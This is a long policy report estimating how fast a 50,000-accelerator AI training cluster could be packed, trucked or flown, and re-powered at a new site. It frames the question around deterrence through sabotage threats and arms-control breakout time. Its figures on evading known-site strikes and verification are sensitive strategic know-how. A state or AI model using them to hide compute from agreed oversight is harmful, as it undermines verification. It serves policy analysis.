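# How fast AI accelerators can be relocated or housed in containerized data centers

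## Why it matters how fast AI hardware can move

Large AI models run on specialized chips, and the companies that train the most capable models keep tens of thousands of these chips together in single data centers. The chips sit in steel cabinets that fit on a truck, so their owner can unplug them and move them elsewhere, even though the site looks permanent, with a heavy electrical supply, a cooling plant, and a building laid out around both. Relocation time is the time from switching off a group of chips at one site to getting useful work out of them at another.

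Speed matters to most owners because idle equipment earns nothing. Governments care because some proposals for AI deterrence and arms control assume that large sites will stay where rivals can see and reach them, and those proposals are hard to judge without knowing whether a move takes weeks or years.

### Accelerators, racks and clusters

An accelerator is a chip built for training or running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company NVIDIA, which do large numbers of simple multiplications at once. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs, and nearly all of that work is this kind of arithmetic.

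A rack is the cabinet that holds computers in a data center. It used to be little more than a set of shelves for servers, which the operator bought separately and which commonly had eight accelerators each. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack-scale system, meaning the maker sells the cabinet and its contents as one machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a page of the product's documentation, lists 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and two ordinary processors, for a total of 72 accelerators. Nine more trays hold switches that pass data between the accelerators. The rack also contains power shelves, a thick metal bar that distributes current down the back, and pipes for liquid coolant. More than 5,000 copper cables at the rear connect the accelerators.

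A cluster is a set of racks networked so they can all work on one job. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes building one in units of eight racks, or 576 accelerators. One network carries traffic between racks, and a second connects them to storage, which must handle thousands of chips reading and writing at once.

So many accelerators are put in one place partly because training a large model takes so much arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took 38 billion petaflops, where a petaflop is a million billion operations. That was 50 times what Meta's Llama 2 70B had needed a year earlier. Williams, in *This is what Nvidia's Exaflop supercomputer-in-a-rack looks like*, gives 20 petaflops per second as the reported peak of a single GB200-generation accelerator. At that rate, one chip would need about 60 years to train Llama 3.1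 405B. The peak applies only to very low-precision arithmetic, and real training falls well short of it.

So developers split the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. In one common scheme, tensor parallelism, each accelerator calculates a slice of every layer of the model and must send its result to all the others in its group before the next layer can start. NVIDIA points out that any delay leaves expensive chips idle. Each accelerator in an NVL72 can therefore exchange 1.8 terabytes of data per second with its neighbors, 36 times what a fast 400-gigabit Ethernet link carries. Copper wiring can carry data that fast only over very short distances, which is why the 72 chips share one cabinet. Traffic between cabinets is lighter and uses slower links, but delays affect it too.

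AI jobs have grown until one can fill a whole cluster. Arnold and Bowman (2025), two engineers at Meta, report that in 2022 the company's clusters held about 6,000 accelerators and a single job used 128 to 512 of them. A year later, the clusters held 16,000 to 24,000 accelerators, and one job used 16,000. In 2024 and 2025, Meta had clusters of more than 100,000.

### Deterrence that depends on exposed sites

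Concentrating AI hardware on this scale makes it a target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this theory, a state that comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, threatens its rivals' survival because it could either lose control of the system or keep control and dominate everyone else. Its rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

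The sabotage escalates in steps. Spying is the mildest, followed by covert tampering, such as an insider corrupting training data or a hacker spoiling a training run. Open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant come next, then physical attacks on the site, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, but they remain a threat if milder methods fail.

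Much of this sabotage works wherever the chips are, because a disloyal engineer or malicious code on the servers can move with the project. But to launch a missile at the data center or attack a nearby power plant, the attacker has to know where the chips are. The speed of relocation therefore matters for these attacks, which are on the upper part of the escalation ladder.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, so a determined state might bury its data center. They estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long as a standard build, adding several years, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Enlarging the underground site tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

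This argument is largely about time. A bunker is a poor escape because the rival has years to notice it and respond. Moving the chips would be another way to escape the same threat, and its value would also depend on how long it took. If 50,000 accelerators could leave a known site and be running elsewhere within two weeks, a missile might hit an empty hall. If the move took a year and needed a new substation that satellites could photograph, the rival would have plenty of warning. Speed also matters for replacement after an attack, because the threat to destroy a site is weaker if the victim can have another one running by the next month.

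In arms control, this kind of margin is called breakout time. In nuclear agreements, it usually means how long a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. More generally, it is the time a state would need to get from a position it agreed to keep to one that the agreement exists to prevent. If two governments agreed to keep their largest clusters at declared sites above ground, the breakout time would be how long either would need to get a cluster of that size running somewhere the other could not find or reach. This includes the time to relocate the hardware and the time to prepare the destination, though a state can prepare the destination while the old site is still running. A short move gives the other side a long warning if it follows two years of visible construction, but very little if the new building was already prepared and nobody had noticed it.

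Hendrycks and colleagues already suggest agreements of this sort against fortifying data centers. They point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. People disagree about whether mobile hardware would undermine deterrence, and about whether deterrence that relies on physical attack is desirable at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

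### The strikes of March 2026

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of them, in the United Arab Emirates, took direct hits. A drone that landed near the third, in Bahrain, damaged it. According to AWS, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the equipment, and in some places the water used to fight the fires did further damage. The company's sites have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which keep out intruders but don't stop drones. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, said data centers are hard to hide because they are so large.

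AWS responded by telling customers to shift their work to other regions rather than by moving machines. Customers could do this because Amazon runs its services at many sites and keeps capacity elsewhere. The owner of a frontier training cluster can shift its work only if a second cluster of similar size is available.

Recovery was slow. In the first days, AWS reported progress at the Emirati sites. Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reported that six months later, AWS announced it could not restore the resources and data held only in one of its three Emirati zones (a zone is a group of data centers isolated from other zones), and that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the struck sites as still offline in mid-September.

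Those six months are weak evidence of how quickly a determined owner could replace a data center and be running again. The war continued after March, and in July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), so later attacks may partly explain the state of that region in September. A company may also decide not to rebuild within range of the next strike. And these were general cloud facilities, with no sign that any of them housed a frontier training cluster. The strikes are still good evidence that cheap weapons can put a large data center out of action.

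### Two routes to a new site

One way to get a cluster working somewhere else is to move the existing chips into another building. How soon they can run again depends almost entirely on the state of the new site. At best, it already has enough electricity and the pipework for liquid-cooled racks, because it was built for the purpose or recently held similar machines. A powered shell has a roof, a floor and a working electricity supply, but no computers and often no cooling suited to such dense racks. At an unprepared site, such as an old warehouse or an open field, the chips can arrive long before there is a power supply to run them.

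The other way is to do without most of the building by using a container data center, which is a data center packed into one or more units roughly the size of a shipping container. A factory installs the power and cooling equipment, a truck delivers the unit, and workers connect it on site. Some containers hold only part of what a data center needs. The accelerators inside may be new. If they come from an older cluster instead, the owner still has to dismantle and ship that cluster, and the container saves only construction time at the destination. Neither way supplies electricity, and fifty thousand accelerators draw the same power in containers as in a conventional building.

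### The reference cluster

How long a move takes depends on the size of the cluster, so this report uses one example throughout. The reference cluster has 50,000 accelerators in GB200 NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 72 accelerators, so the cluster needs 695 racks.

| | One rack | 695 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 50,040 |
| Weight | 1.36 tonnes | about 950 tonnes |
| Electrical draw | 132 kW | about 92 MW |
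| Heat carried off by liquid | 115 kW | about 80 MW |
| Heat carried off by air | 17 kW | about 12 MW |

The power figures come from HPE, a server maker that sells the GB200 rack. Supermicro (2025), another maker, lists 125 to 135 kW per rack, while NVIDIA lists about 120 kW, which would lower the cluster's total to 83 MW. The higher number is safer for planning because a site with too little power cannot run every rack at full load.

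The weight is less certain. It comes from Williams, writing in the trade press about a rack displayed at an NVIDIA conference in 2024. The next model, the GB300 NVL72, has the same tray layout, and HPE's specification lists it at 3,300 pounds, or about 1.5 tonnes, when full of coolant. At that weight, 695 racks would come to about 1,040 tonnes, so 950 tonnes is about right and perhaps a little low. The racks take up little room. HPE's GB300 rack is 60 centimeters wide and 107 centimeters deep, so 695 of them standing edge to edge would cover less than two tennis courts.

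The 92 MW covers only the computing load. It excludes the pumps, chillers and fans that remove the heat, as well as storage and the network equipment between racks. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* sets the requirement for a unit of eight racks at 1.2 MW, or 150 kW per rack, which would make 104 MW for the reference cluster. The extra 12 MW or so presumably covers supporting equipment and some margin.

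The reference cluster is large by 2026 standards but well short of the largest. It is at most half the size of the clusters that Arnold and Bowman describe for 2024 and 2025, and developers now plan single campuses of a gigawatt or more. At 132 kW per rack, a gigawatt of computing load would run about 7,600 racks with some 545,000 accelerators, eleven times as many as the reference cluster has. Moving a site that size need not take eleven times as long, because more crews and trucks can work at the same time. But its owner would have to find a gigawatt of power at the new location, and far fewer places can supply that than can supply 92 MW.

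## Dismantling, packing and shipping the racks

The owner of the reference cluster has to move 695 racks out of one building and onto vehicles. Manufacturers' manuals describe each step but rarely give its duration, so any total labor figure is an estimate based on counts of cables, trays and racks.

### Saving the work and unplugging the racks

Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and whatever else the job needs to resume. An operator can therefore stop a run without losing much if the latest checkpoint is safe. Checkpoints usually go to the cluster's shared storage, but operators can also write quick temporary ones to the drives inside the compute trays (NVIDIA, 2025). Each tray treats its four data drives as one volume with no spare copy, so one drive failure in transit ruins the whole volume. Before the shutdown, the operator has to copy anything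 that exists only on those drives to shared storage. This should be a small part of the 192 petabytes the reference cluster's trays can hold, because the drives mainly keep copies of data already in shared storage. The owner must also move the shared storage machines or send their contents over a network.

*Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper* (Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues) advises operators to secure all data first, because an old machine may not start again after a halt, and to collect each machine's passwords and records of its quirks. Crews then disconnect power, network and coolant, in that order. NVIDIA warns that standby power stays on for as long as the system is plugged in, so pressing the power button isn't enough.

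Each compute tray has four ports for the network between racks and four more for storage and management traffic. If every port is in use, workers have to unplug 144 cables per rack, or about 100,000 for the cluster. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a blog post from an installation contractor, gives figures that add up to 126 cables for the newer GB300 rack. Each rack also has up to eight power cables, and pulling one out may take two people, according to Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack*. The thousands of copper cables that join the accelerators stay in place if the rack travels whole.

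Labeling takes much of this time, and it helps only when another crew has to recable the racks. An owner who has already installed new cables at the destination can leave the old ones behind and skip most of the labeling. Owners in a hurry may skip other steps too, as Twitter did when it moved servers in late 2022.

### Draining or sealing the coolant

The quickest way to deal with the coolant is to close the valves, disconnect the hoses and ship the rack with the coolant inside. Gonzalez and colleagues note that this also saves time and coolant at the destination. However, Lenovo's limits for an unpowered GB300 rack are 10 to 70°C when it contains PG25, a common coolant of water and propylene glycol, compared with −40 to 70°C when it contains pressurized nitrogen. A rack filled with PG25 would therefore need a heated truck for much of the year in much of the United States.

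Technicians drain the equipment by blowing the liquid out with compressed air, then fill the pipes with nitrogen to prevent corrosion and biological growth. The nitrogen also helps reveal leaks, because a crew at the destination can check whether the pressure has held. Gonzalez and colleagues say a change of altitude during air freight can lower the reading somewhat, whereas a leak releases all the pressure.

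Draining a rack takes little time. Lenovo's manuals call for about five minutes of compressed air for a compute tray and about ten for a manifold, the vertical pipe that feeds coolant to the trays, when technicians service these parts separately. HPE sells a filling station for whole racks and a hand pump for filling and draining, so crews can drain a rack without taking it apart. Allowing two people an hour per rack seems reasonable, including the nitrogen but not the later refilling at the new site.

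### Whole racks, stripped racks and single servers

Racks like these can travel fully assembled. SHI, a company that builds and configures racks for customers, ships them in reusable wooden crates. Each crate has sensors for tilt, shock and location, plus a light sensor that shows whether anyone has opened it. The receiving crew can use the readings to decide which racks to inspect most carefully.

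To crate a rack, the crew unbolts it from the floor, rolls it to a packing area and fastens it to a pallet. Small items can delay this. An older HP guide says the company's cushioned shipping pallets can be used only once, so the owner may need 695 new ones. Oracle's *Unpacking Information* says buyers of one of its systems should keep the brackets that hold the rack to the pallet, because Oracle doesn't sell replacements. It also says to use professional movers, since a rack that tips over can kill someone.

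The building must also be able to carry the load. NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure* says that the whole route from the server room to the loading dock must support the equipment and whatever is carrying it. A full cabinet of the older DGX H100 servers, which have eight accelerators each, weighs about 680 kilograms, half as much as an NVL72. NVIDIA estimates that a single point under that cabinet bears a third of its weight. By the same rule, an NVL72 would put about 450 kilograms on one point. A building that housed these racks can presumably bear this load, but a warehouse or an older data center at the destination may not.

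If the floor, doors or elevators can't take a full rack, the crew has to strip it. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* gives the procedure for a GB300 rack. A technician slides the tray onto a lift, caps its connectors, removes its rails, drains it, fills it with nitrogen and tags it with the pressure reading. The tray then goes into a bag and a cushioned carton, with at most four cartons to a pallet. Lenovo also warns that the rack could tip if several trays are left open at once, so several workers can't pull trays from the same rack at the same time.

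Removing the 18 compute trays and nine switch trays from a GB300 NVL72 rack cuts its weight by about 675 kilograms, or about half. But it turns 695 racks into nearly 19,500 separate objects. The crew may also have to record which slot each tray came from. Oxide's *Physical Installation*, a guide to a different rack-scale computer, says the units inside aren't interchangeable and must go back into their original slots.

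Moving more objects also creates more chances to drop one. According to Nefab's *Why Secure Server Rack Logistics Are Now Critical to AI Data Centers*, most failures happen during loading, unloading and repositioning rather than on the drive. Nefab sells packaging and offers no data for this claim, though it fits the warnings about tipping in the manufacturers' manuals. Shipping whole racks involves less handling, but one bad fall can damage 72 accelerators.

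Eight-accelerator servers are easier to handle. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* lists the DGX H100 at 130 kilograms, or 191 kilograms boxed on its own pallet. Two people with a server lift can take one out of its cabinet, and it is air-cooled, so there is no coolant to drain. But 50,000 accelerators would fill 6,250 of these servers. Each accelerator would account for about 24 kilograms boxed, or 16 kilograms unpacked, compared with 19 unpacked for the NVL72, so the older design saves little total weight. Its accelerators also do less computing, so an owner would have to move more of them to relocate the same computing power.

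### How many crew-hours it takes

For an NVL72 that travels whole, a plausible allowance looks like this:

| Task | Person-hours per rack |
|---|---|
| Shut down, check serial numbers, save settings | 1 |
| Label and unplug 144 cables, at two minutes each | 5 |
| Disconnect power cables and coolant hoses | 1 |
| Drain and fill with nitrogen | 2 |
| Unbolt, roll out, crate and load (four people, two hours) | 8 |
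| Total | 17 |

For 695 racks, this comes to about 12,000 person-hours. The allowance for cables is probably generous. Introl reports that an experienced pair installs the fiber for one rack in 2.8 hours, or 5.6 person-hours, and removal should be faster.

Stripping the racks affects the labor estimate more than any other assumption. If two people need half an hour to remove, drain and pack each tray, the 27 trays add 27 person-hours per rack, and the total for the cluster rises to about 31,000 person-hours. By comparison, taking twice as long to crate and load a rack would add eight person-hours, shipping it full of coolant would save two, and unplugging cables twice as fast would save two or three.

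| Method | Person-hours for about 50,000 accelerators | Minutes per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 racks, whole | 12,000 | 14 |
| NVL72 racks, stripped | 31,000 | 37 |
| Eight-accelerator servers | 16,000 | 19 |

The last row assumes that two people spend 75 minutes on each server. Stripped racks are clearly the slowest, but the gap between whole racks and single servers is too small to mean much, given how rough the inputs are.

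Two hundred workers, each working eight productive hours a day, could pack the racks whole in about seven and a half days, or strip and pack them in 19. One hundred workers would take twice as long. Finding qualified workers may be harder than paying them. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* reserves service work for Lenovo-certified technicians, or for people who have the full technical information and accept the risks. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* tells owners to contact the company's support staff for help moving a system. Ordinary movers can do much of the crating, but somebody on each team has to know the equipment.

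### Trucks, insurers and permits

US federal law lets a truck travel without a special permit if it is at most 102 inches (2.6 meters) wide and weighs at most 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) loaded. Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, calculate that this leaves about 48,000 pounds (24 short tons) for cargo. An NVL72 weighs 3,000 pounds, so a truck can carry 16, and the cluster needs 44 loads. If each rack's crate adds 500 pounds, a truck can carry 13 racks, and the cluster needs 54 loads. A standard trailer has floor space to spare.

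But insurers may not allow 13 racks on a truck. Bontigui and colleagues report that expensive AI racks may travel only one or two at a time, because no insurer wants to cover the loss of a full trailer. They also heard of a large payout after a truck carrying a large backup-power module tipped over in West Virginia. The cluster needs 348 loads at two racks per truck, or 695 at one.

| Limit | Racks per truck | Truckloads |
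|---|---|---|
| Weight, without crates | 16 | 44 |
| Weight, with crates | 13 | 54 |
| Insurer allows two racks | 2 | 348 |
| Insurer allows one rack | 1 | 695 |

The insurer's limit therefore raises the number of trucks needed more than tenfold, but it is a commercial limit, not a physical or legal one. A government, or a company that is rich enough and in enough of a hurry, can ignore it by bearing the risk of loss itself. In cases that matter for deterrence, the lower truck counts may well be the relevant ones.

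The loads in the table cover only the accelerator racks. NVIDIA's H100 design adds two racks of switches, storage and management servers for every eight accelerator racks. At that ratio, the reference cluster would have about 170 more racks to move, although some may be lighter or cheap enough to share a truck.

Cost isn't much of an obstacle to moving the racks. Bontigui and colleagues put the cost of hauling an oversize module at $12 to $14 per mile. Even at that rate, 695 trucks driving 500 miles would cost between $4 million and $5 million. By comparison, Williams suggests that a single NVL72 rack could cost millions.

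Permits don't delay the racks either, because a 60-centimeter-wide rack fits easily within the legal width. They can delay the large factory-built power or cooling modules that the new site may need. An ordinary oversize permit costs only $15 to $100 per state, according to Bontigui and colleagues. But a load wider than roughly 16 feet (4.9 meters) usually counts as a superload, so state engineers must check the bridges on its route. Each state's review takes 7 to 21 days, so crossing four states adds four to twelve weeks if the reviews run one after another. Escort rules also restrict the module's travel hours.

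Superload thresholds vary by state, so a module may be a superload in one state but not in the next. Virginia's thresholds are 18 feet or 250,000 pounds, while Ohio's are 14 feet or 120,000 pounds. Even a small module can need a permit because of its weight. A Schneider module that supplies 500 kilowatts weighs 50,000 pounds, slightly more than the cargo a truck can carry without a permit.

Suppliers avoid some of this by designing equipment for road transport. A module inside a standard 40-foot shipping container is 96 inches wide, so it needs no width permit in any state. Amazon designs some of its equipment to travel on low trailers that fit under bridges. Vibration and braking in transit can strain a module more than normal operation does, so Aligned, a data center developer, sent a 3-megawatt module fitted with force sensors from Utah to Omaha and back.

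### Cargo aircraft

Flying makes sense mainly when the destination is across an ocean or beyond reliable roads. A Boeing 777 freighter, a common long-haul cargo plane, carries roughly 100 tonnes and has 27 pallet positions on its main deck, each about 2.4 by 3.2 meters. The racks have to go on that deck because the lower hold is only about 1.6 meters high, and HPE lists its GB300 rack at 2.5 meters tall.

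Weight limits the plane to 62 crated racks at about 1.6 tonnes each, so moving the cluster takes 12 flights. The deck has floor space for 108 racks, enough to move the cluster in seven flights, if the crates measure about 1.0 by 1.4 meters and so fit four to a pallet.

Floor space limits a military C-17 more than weight does. It can lift about 77 tonnes, or 48 crated racks, so by weight alone the move would take 15 flights. But it has 18 pallet positions, and a standard military pallet can support only two of these crates, so the move would take 20. Bontigui and colleagues note that a C-17 can also carry a 40-foot container, which would let an air force fly in some of the smaller data center modules.

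Four 777 freighters making one round trip a day would finish moving the racks in three days, but crews couldn't pack the racks that quickly. Insurance is a bigger problem by air than by road, since one plane would carry 62 racks and an insurer may object to three on a truck. A commercial owner would need special cover or have to accept the risk.

### Days or weeks

Packing and driving overlap, so the slower one limits the speed of the move. Suppose 200 workers pack whole racks and 100 trucks carry them 500 miles. Each truck can deliver a load one day and return empty the next, so the fleet delivers 50 loads a day. At two racks per truck, the trucks need seven days and just about keep up with the packers, so the last rack arrives eight or nine days after the shutdown. At one rack per truck, the move takes about two weeks. Without the insurer's limit, a much smaller fleet would be enough, but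 the move would still take eight or nine days because the crews can't pack faster.

If the crews have to strip every rack, the same 200 people need about three weeks, and 100 people need more than five. An ocean crossing by ship would add weeks.

These times assume that the crates, trucks and technicians are ready on the day of the shutdown. This is easier in a planned move than a sudden one, because the owner can arrange them while the cluster is still running. The first racks reach the new site within a day or two of leaving, so installation can start before the rest arrive. Transport takes one to two weeks if the owner is prepared, the racks are shipped whole and the road is usable.

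## Getting electric power to the new site

The racks can reach a new site within two weeks, but the site may need years to get enough electricity to run them. This delay, called time to power, usually determines when a relocated cluster can restart.

Companies accept expensive temporary power if it arrives sooner, because a long delay can cost them more than high electricity prices. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data center full of GB200 racks, which is close to the reference cluster in size. In this model, opening a year late costs an American owner about $540 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs about $440 million.

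### How much power the site needs

The racks' 92 MW doesn't include the cooling equipment or the electricity that transformers and cables lose as heat. Engineers allow for this with an overhead factor, which is the ratio of the site's total draw to the draw of its computers. With a factor of 1.2, the reference cluster needs:

695 racks × 132 kW × 1.2 = about 110 MW

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a factor of 1.15, which gives 106 MW. Combining that factor with NVIDIA's lower figure of 120 kW per rack gives 96 MW. The total could also be higher, because NVIDIA's design allows 104 MW for the racks and supporting equipment, which comes to 125 MW with the 1.2 factor. A site with only 90 MW could still run most of the cluster, but the owner would have to leave some racks off or run them all below full speed.

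### From the power line to the rack

Grid electricity for a site this large usually arrives on a line carrying more than 100,000 volts. At the substation, a large power transformer lowers this to medium voltage, which is tens of thousands of volts. The current then passes through switchgear, a set of switches and breakers that route power and cut off faulty circuits. Smaller transformers next to the building lower the voltage again. Inside, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) cover the first few minutes of an outage, until backup generators start. Power distribution units then split the supply into circuits for the racks.

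Estimates of the wait for a power transformer vary widely, partly because they cover different sizes. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the average at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* repeats roughly that average and gives three to five years for the biggest units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits of over 12 months for most units and over 24 months for the largest. A 110 MW site can use two or three medium-sized transformers instead of one very large one, so a wait of one to two and a half years seems a reasonable estimate.

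The wait for most other parts is shorter. *Supply chain* (2026), a market survey by the construction consultancy Linesight, gives lead times of roughly 30 to 40 weeks in the Americas for switchgear, UPS units and power distribution units. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says medium-voltage switchgear can take up to 80 weeks. Giga Energy, an equipment vendor, gives 40 weeks or more for the smaller transformers.

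Linesight found the longest waits for large generators, at 100 to 105 weeks in the Americas and 85 to 90 in Asia-Pacific and the Gulf. It considers them the item that decides many construction schedules. But a training cluster can run without backup generators. In a power cut, it loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart, whereas a cloud data center would cut off its customers. The cluster still needs enough battery power to keep coolant moving while the racks shut down.

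| Component | Wait for new equipment in 2026 | Ways to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 1 to 2.5 years, longer for the biggest | Find a spare or a canceled order; generate power on site |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 30 to 80 weeks | Find a canceled order; reuse the old site's |
| Smaller transformers | 40 weeks or more | Find a canceled order; reuse the old site's |
| UPS and power distribution units | 30 to 40 weeks | Reuse the old site's |
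| Large backup generators | 100 to 105 weeks | Rent them or do without |

Electrical equipment in stock is scarce, and Giga Energy says late buyers end up looking for other buyers' canceled orders. The owner of a relocated cluster could instead reuse equipment from the old site, which already has roughly the right capacity. Crews could truck the UPS units, distribution units and some of the switchgear to the new building in weeks. However, they can't start until the old site shuts down, and electricians then have to reinstall and test everything. If the cluster's owner was a tenant at the old site, it may not own any of this equipment.

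Reusing the main transformer is harder. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that manufacturers make large transformers to order, so one from the old site may not suit the voltage of the new line. It can also weigh more than 100 tonnes. On-site generation often avoids the problem because generators of this size usually produce medium voltage and can feed the site's switchgear without a large transformer.

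### Four sources of power

An owner looking for 110 MW can use spare capacity in an existing data center, take over another building with a large grid connection, generate electricity on site, or wait for a new grid connection. The ranges below are rough estimates that assume the building exists and the owner has no electrical equipment on order.

| Source | Likely time to power | Main condition |
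|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity in a data center | Days to weeks; months if the rack wiring needs replacing | Enough of the building is empty |
| Factory or bitcoin mine with a live connection | 3 to 10 months | The connection is large enough |
| Rented turbines | 2 to 6 months | Machines and a gas pipeline are available |
| New on-site power plant | 12 to 18 months | The manufacturer can deliver |
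| New grid connection | 2 to 3 years; 5 to 10 in crowded areas | The grid has room |

These waits add to the time the cluster spends switched off only if the owner hasn't prepared the new supply in advance.

### Buildings that already have power

Spare data center capacity is by far the fastest source of power, but it is hard to say how much exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity. That count is now too low because it predates most of the recent AI construction. It is also a poor measure of spare capacity because it includes data centers that are already full. A 10 MW data center could hold only about a tenth of the reference cluster, so an owner who wanted to keep the cluster together would have far fewer than 500 candidates.

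A company has to find an empty data hall or pay someone to leave. A government could order the current users out, which would make many more buildings available. Scher and Thiergart report that more than 80 percent of data center power goes to work other than AI. Moving banks, hospitals and government services out would take time and cause damage, though a state might accept that in a crisis.

Even an empty data center may need new wiring. Many older halls supply around 10 kW to each rack, while an NVL72 rack needs 132 kW. The building may have enough power in total but no way to deliver 132 kW to each rack. Obtaining new distribution units could then add most of a year, unless the owner brings them from the old site.

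A factory with heavy machinery may have a large grid connection, but a big building doesn't guarantee one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its first Colossus cluster in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*, the site ran on temporary gas turbines from the time it came online. A 150 MW grid connection came later. Using the factory meant xAI didn't have to construct a building, but the company still had to find most of the power elsewhere.

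Bitcoin mines are a closer match. A large mine runs racks of specialized computers day and night, so it already has a substation, transformers and switchgear. Its owner can switch off the mining machines and use their electricity for AI hardware. Mines usually lack a UPS, liquid cooling and wiring for dense racks. Some get cheap electricity in return for switching off when the grid is short of power, and a new occupant might have to accept the same terms. If the connection is big enough, the power supply could be ready in three to ten months, depending mainly on whether the new occupant already has the missing electrical equipment.

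### New gas plants

Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the equipment still takes time to get. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared 20 large AI data centers in the United States, measuring the time from the start of each project to the first working phase. Projects that relied mainly on on-site power took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers use more cautious estimates of 18 and 30 months because the sample probably favors unusually fast projects and equipment has since become scarcer. These times include constructing the buildings, so an owner with a finished building might need somewhat less time.

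The wait for generating equipment depends heavily on its type. Turbines of about 50 MW or more take at least two to three years, and GE Vernova has sold its output through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner. Reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines, take one to three years, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, take three to four months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They cost much more than the alternatives, but an owner who would lose half a billion dollars from a year's delay might still buy them.

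In New Albany, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building two off-grid gas plants of 200 MW each for Meta, under a ten-year contract. Either plant could power the reference cluster and have 90 MW left over. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* (2026) described them as nearly complete in June 2026, about a year after construction began. That year doesn't include the time Williams spent ordering turbines or engines, so a new buyer should expect to wait longer.

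### xAI's temporary turbines

Renting turbines is faster than buying them, and xAI has rented more than anyone else. Its Memphis site began operating in June 2024, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* reports that xAI eventually had up to 35 turbines there, with a combined capacity of up to 421 MW.

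For its second large cluster, xAI generated the power across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it bought a former Duke Energy power plant in mid-2025. On July 29, the state told xAI that it could run temporary turbines there without an air permit. Seven weeks later, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) reported in *xAI's Colossus 2* that seven 35 MW turbines were running. Their combined capacity was 245 MW, more than twice what the reference cluster needs. Gaffney (2026) reported in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the site had 69 temporary turbines and about 1,775 MW of capacity by July 2026.

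| Site | Date | Generating equipment | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis | 2024–25 | Up to 35 temporary turbines | 421 MW |
| xAI, Southaven | September 2025 | 7 temporary turbines | 245 MW |
| xAI, Southaven | July 2026 | 69 temporary turbines | 1,775 MW |
| Meta, New Albany | June 2026 | Two permanent plants, nearly complete | 400 MW |

Seven weeks is probably close to the best case. xAI had the site of an old power plant and already had a turbine supplier. Most of its turbines came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents them out. In September 2025, Solaris owned about 600 MW of turbines, and about 400 MW of that served xAI. Solaris also leased turbines from other companies to keep up with demand. Another customer looking for 110 MW at short notice would have needed almost a fifth of Solaris's fleet.

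### What trailer-mounted turbines can supply

The turbines at Southaven are mounted on trailers, and a small number can run the reference cluster. The 15 turbines that xAI later received permission to run in Memphis have a combined capacity of 247 MW, or about 16.5 MW each. Seven of that model would supply 110 MW, and one or two more would allow for breakdowns and maintenance. Four 35 MW turbines would also be enough, with a fifth as a spare.

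Fuel is harder to move than the turbines. At 35 percent efficiency, turbines supplying 110 MW burn about 25 million cubic feet (700,000 cubic meters) of gas a day, which in practice requires a pipeline. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that xAI built a gas main to feed its Memphis site. Many turbines can also burn diesel, but the cluster would need about 750,000 liters a day, or more than 20 tanker trucks. An owner could keep that up for a few days or perhaps weeks, but sustaining it through a months-long training project would be difficult.

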